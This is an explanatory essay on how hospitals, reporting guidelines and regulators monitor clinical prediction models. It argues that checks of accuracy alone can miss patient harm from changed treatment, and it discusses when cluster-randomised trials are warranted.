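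Checks are becoming more common. In 2023, 63% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% had done so for bias. (A separate analysis of the 2023 survey answers, summarised by the University of Minnesota, gives 61% for accuracy and the same figure for bias.) But hospitals' resources differ greatly, and in 2024, 62% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system monitored all or most of their models after deployment, compared with 38% of independent hospitals.

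These figures probably make hospitals look somewhat better than they are. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only 51% responded. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, ownership and location, but a hospital with nobody in charge of its models may be less likely to answer questions about them. Even among hospitals that monitored their models, most had no continuous check for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or care change, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

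*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals in the broader 2025 survey used prediction models, whether or not these were part of the records software. Use hadn't necessarily fallen since 2024, because Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" as not using a model, while the earlier analysis left those answers out. They also found that 41% of hospitals used AI to recommend treatments, where a wrong choice could directly harm a patient.

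None of these surveys shows how many hospitals check the effects on patients. The 2024 question was about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". The American Hospital Association (2026) has since expanded the wording to "monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact", but hospitals still give one answer for all three. A hospital that recalculates the AUC every year would therefore give the same answer as one that compares death rates before and after deployment. Asking about impact separately would solve this. Hospitals could also be asked whether treatment had changed, which no current question covers.

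Published research has a similar gap. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviews 50 studies, 32 of which reported only technical performance. Eight assessed effects on patient outcomes, but the reviewers counted diagnostic accuracy as one of those outcomes. Only four studies reported deaths. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also found little research that directly compared outcomes after deployment. The strongest evidence on monitoring came mainly from rich countries and from fields such as radiology.

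### What researchers are expected to report

TRIPOD+AI is the main guideline for publishing a medical prediction model. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report, whether they used regression or machine learning. The items include, where relevant, the treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. A reader of a paper on QRISK3, for example, could then learn that its developers had ignored statins started during follow-up. The guideline is meant to make studies transparent, and it sets no minimum standard for the models.

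Collins and colleagues define model evaluation as measuring discrimination, calibration and "clinical utility". The last of these sounds like a measure of whether patients benefit, but their example is decision curve analysis, which researchers can carry out entirely on old records. It gives a model credit for each patient above the treatment threshold who had the outcome, and subtracts a penalty for each one who didn't:

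net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the threshold.

The earlier model gave 500 patients a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 500 a 60% risk, using records from a hospital where nobody took a certain drug. At a threshold of 40%, doctors would treat the second group, in which 300 patients had a heart attack and 200 did not. The net benefit is 0.3 − 0.2 × (0.4/0.6), or about 0.17. Treating everyone would score zero, as would treating no one, so the model appears useful. But the net benefit would be 0.17 whether the drug lowered the second group's risk to 40% or raised it to 70%. The calculation assumes that treatment helps people who would otherwise have the outcome. If trials have already shown that it does, decision curve analysis is a reasonable way to compare models, but it can't show whether the treatment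 harms the people the model selects.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for people who judge such studies, including those who write systematic reviews. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions help a reviewer judge the quality of the work, the risk of bias and whether the study applies to the patients in question. A study could do well on all of these and still describe a model that leads doctors to withhold a treatment that works.

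Neither tool was designed to measure the effects of deployment, so it would be unfair to blame them for not doing so. Collins and colleagues list separate guidelines for early clinical testing (DECIDE-AI) and for reports of randomised trials (CONSORT-AI). But a reporting guideline applies only once someone has done a study, and a developer can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly without testing the model's effect on patients.

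Balcarcel and colleagues object that TRIPOD+AI doesn't require authors to report how predictions, and the treatments that follow them, might affect a model's performance and usefulness after deployment. Van Geloven and colleagues would add a "prediction estimand" to both TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, meaning an exact statement of what the model predicts, including the treatment conditions under which the prediction holds. For a statin decision, "ten-year risk of a heart attack" would be too vague. The developer would have to add "if treated as similar patients were in our records" or "if the patient takes no statin for ten years".

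Van Geloven's group also cite a published response to TRIPOD+AI in which van Amsterdam and others call for developers to report the treatment their model is meant to guide and how they expect treatment decisions to change. Reporting this would take almost no effort and could prevent a good deal of harm. The developers at the radiotherapy centre would have had to write that patients with fast-growing tumours would no longer receive radiotherapy. Any cancer specialist who read that could have asked whether radiotherapy helped those patients, which an AUC of 0.60 would not have prompted them to ask.

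### What regulators look for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers describe certain future updates when they first seek approval for a model, so that they don't need a new approval for each one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined the agency's guiding principles from 2021 and 2023. Both documents mention monitoring for safety after deployment, but the monitoring seems to focus mostly on predictive performance.

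A plan like that could allow a harmful update. Suppose the developer of the radiotherapy model had agreed to retrain it every year and release the new version if it was well calibrated on recent patients and its AUC hadn't fallen. The retrained version described earlier would pass both tests, even though patients were still dying for lack of radiotherapy. The plan would reveal the problem only if it also required the developer to report survival and radiotherapy use in each group.

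Some models fall outside the FDA's device rules. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition protects patients from advice nobody can explain, but it doesn't stop clinicians from following a bad rule they understand. Doctors at the radiotherapy centre could easily have seen that the model gave a low chance of survival because the tumour was growing fast, and they would have agreed that fast growth is a bad sign.

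American transparency rules for health records software rely on disclosure to help hospitals see how developers built and tested a predictive tool. A hospital can learn from this information that a model was trained on patients who were already being treated, but it can't predict how using the model will affect its own patients, because that depends on how its doctors treated them before. The two hospitals that adopted the same heart drug rule would have received identical information from the developer, yet heart attacks fell at one and rose at the other.

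In 2023, the European Medicines Agency published a reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, it recommends planning in advance to monitor models, but only for their predictive performance. A model that stayed accurate while patients did worse would therefore pass this monitoring. The paper is also about medicines, so it isn't a general rule for the models that hospitals use on their wards.

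The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing the problem. Article 15 addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market, and requires developers to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. If the radiotherapy model kept learning from patients whose treatment it had influenced, its developer would have good reason to consider a holdout group or another remedy.

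But the clause would probably not cover the original harm. The first radiotherapy model did not learn after deployment, and it caused deaths from the day the centre began to use it. Its prediction of 40% survival was also correct for the care patients had been getting, so it is hard to call that output biased. It is less clear how the clause applies to a developer who fits a new version each year and releases it as a separate product. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

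Regulators leave many details of monitoring to developers and hospitals. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that American and European authorities stress the importance of monitoring but don't specify how to detect a loss of performance. A hospital can therefore monitor treatment and outcomes as well as the AUC, but one that checks only the AUC may reasonably believe it has done what regulators want.

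Balcarcel and colleagues call for stricter rules, including real-time audits, surveillance after deployment and a requirement to recalibrate models periodically. Surveillance would help if it covered outcomes. Compulsory recalibration could entrench a harmful policy, as it would at the radiotherapy centre. A safer rule would require the hospital to check whether treatment had changed before anyone recalibrated the model.

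### Should every model need a trial?

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best way to show that a model is safe to deploy. Requiring one for every model would be impractical. Researchers publish thousands of prediction models a year, according to Collins and colleagues, and Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a trial can take several years from planning to publication. By then, the patients, treatments or model may have changed. Results from one hospital may also not apply to another where staff respond differently to the model's predictions.

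A trial must be large to detect even a serious harm. Researchers need about 14,700 patients in each group to distinguish a death rate of 10% from one of 11% with 80% power. Randomising wards instead of patients could double the total across both groups to almost 59,000, which a hospital with 20,000 suitable patients a year would take about three years to recruit. An independent hospital with no one to monitor its models could hardly run such a trial alone.

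However, a hospital that skips the trial still exposes its patients to whatever the model does. If deployment raised the death rate in that hospital from 10% to 11%, 200 more patients would die each year, and the hospital might check only the AUC, which could stay steady. Balcarcel and colleagues criticise the rush to build models into records software because it is based on the assumption that deployment carries no risk. The kidney alerts give reason to doubt that assumption, since they were correct but were followed by more deaths at two hospitals. A trial needn't cost as much as a typical drug trial, because the outcomes are already in the hospital's records and a hospital that plans to introduce a model ward by ward can choose the order at random.

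Trials can be useful even for models that are updated often. An update matters to patients mainly if it changes their care, and the developer can count in advance how many patients would cross the treatment threshold. If hardly any would, the earlier trial remains a reasonable guide. But an update that would take a treatment away from a whole group is in effect a new treatment policy, and the earlier trial provides little evidence about its effects.

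The same reasoning can help decide which models need a trial. The case for a trial is strongest when a prediction could lead doctors to withhold a treatment that might work, particularly if the outcome is death. It is much weaker when a model only prompts doctors to offer more people a treatment that trials have shown to help similar patients. When a full trial isn't feasible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies as the next best option. These could show whose treatment changes, though they would usually be too small to rule out a rise in deaths.
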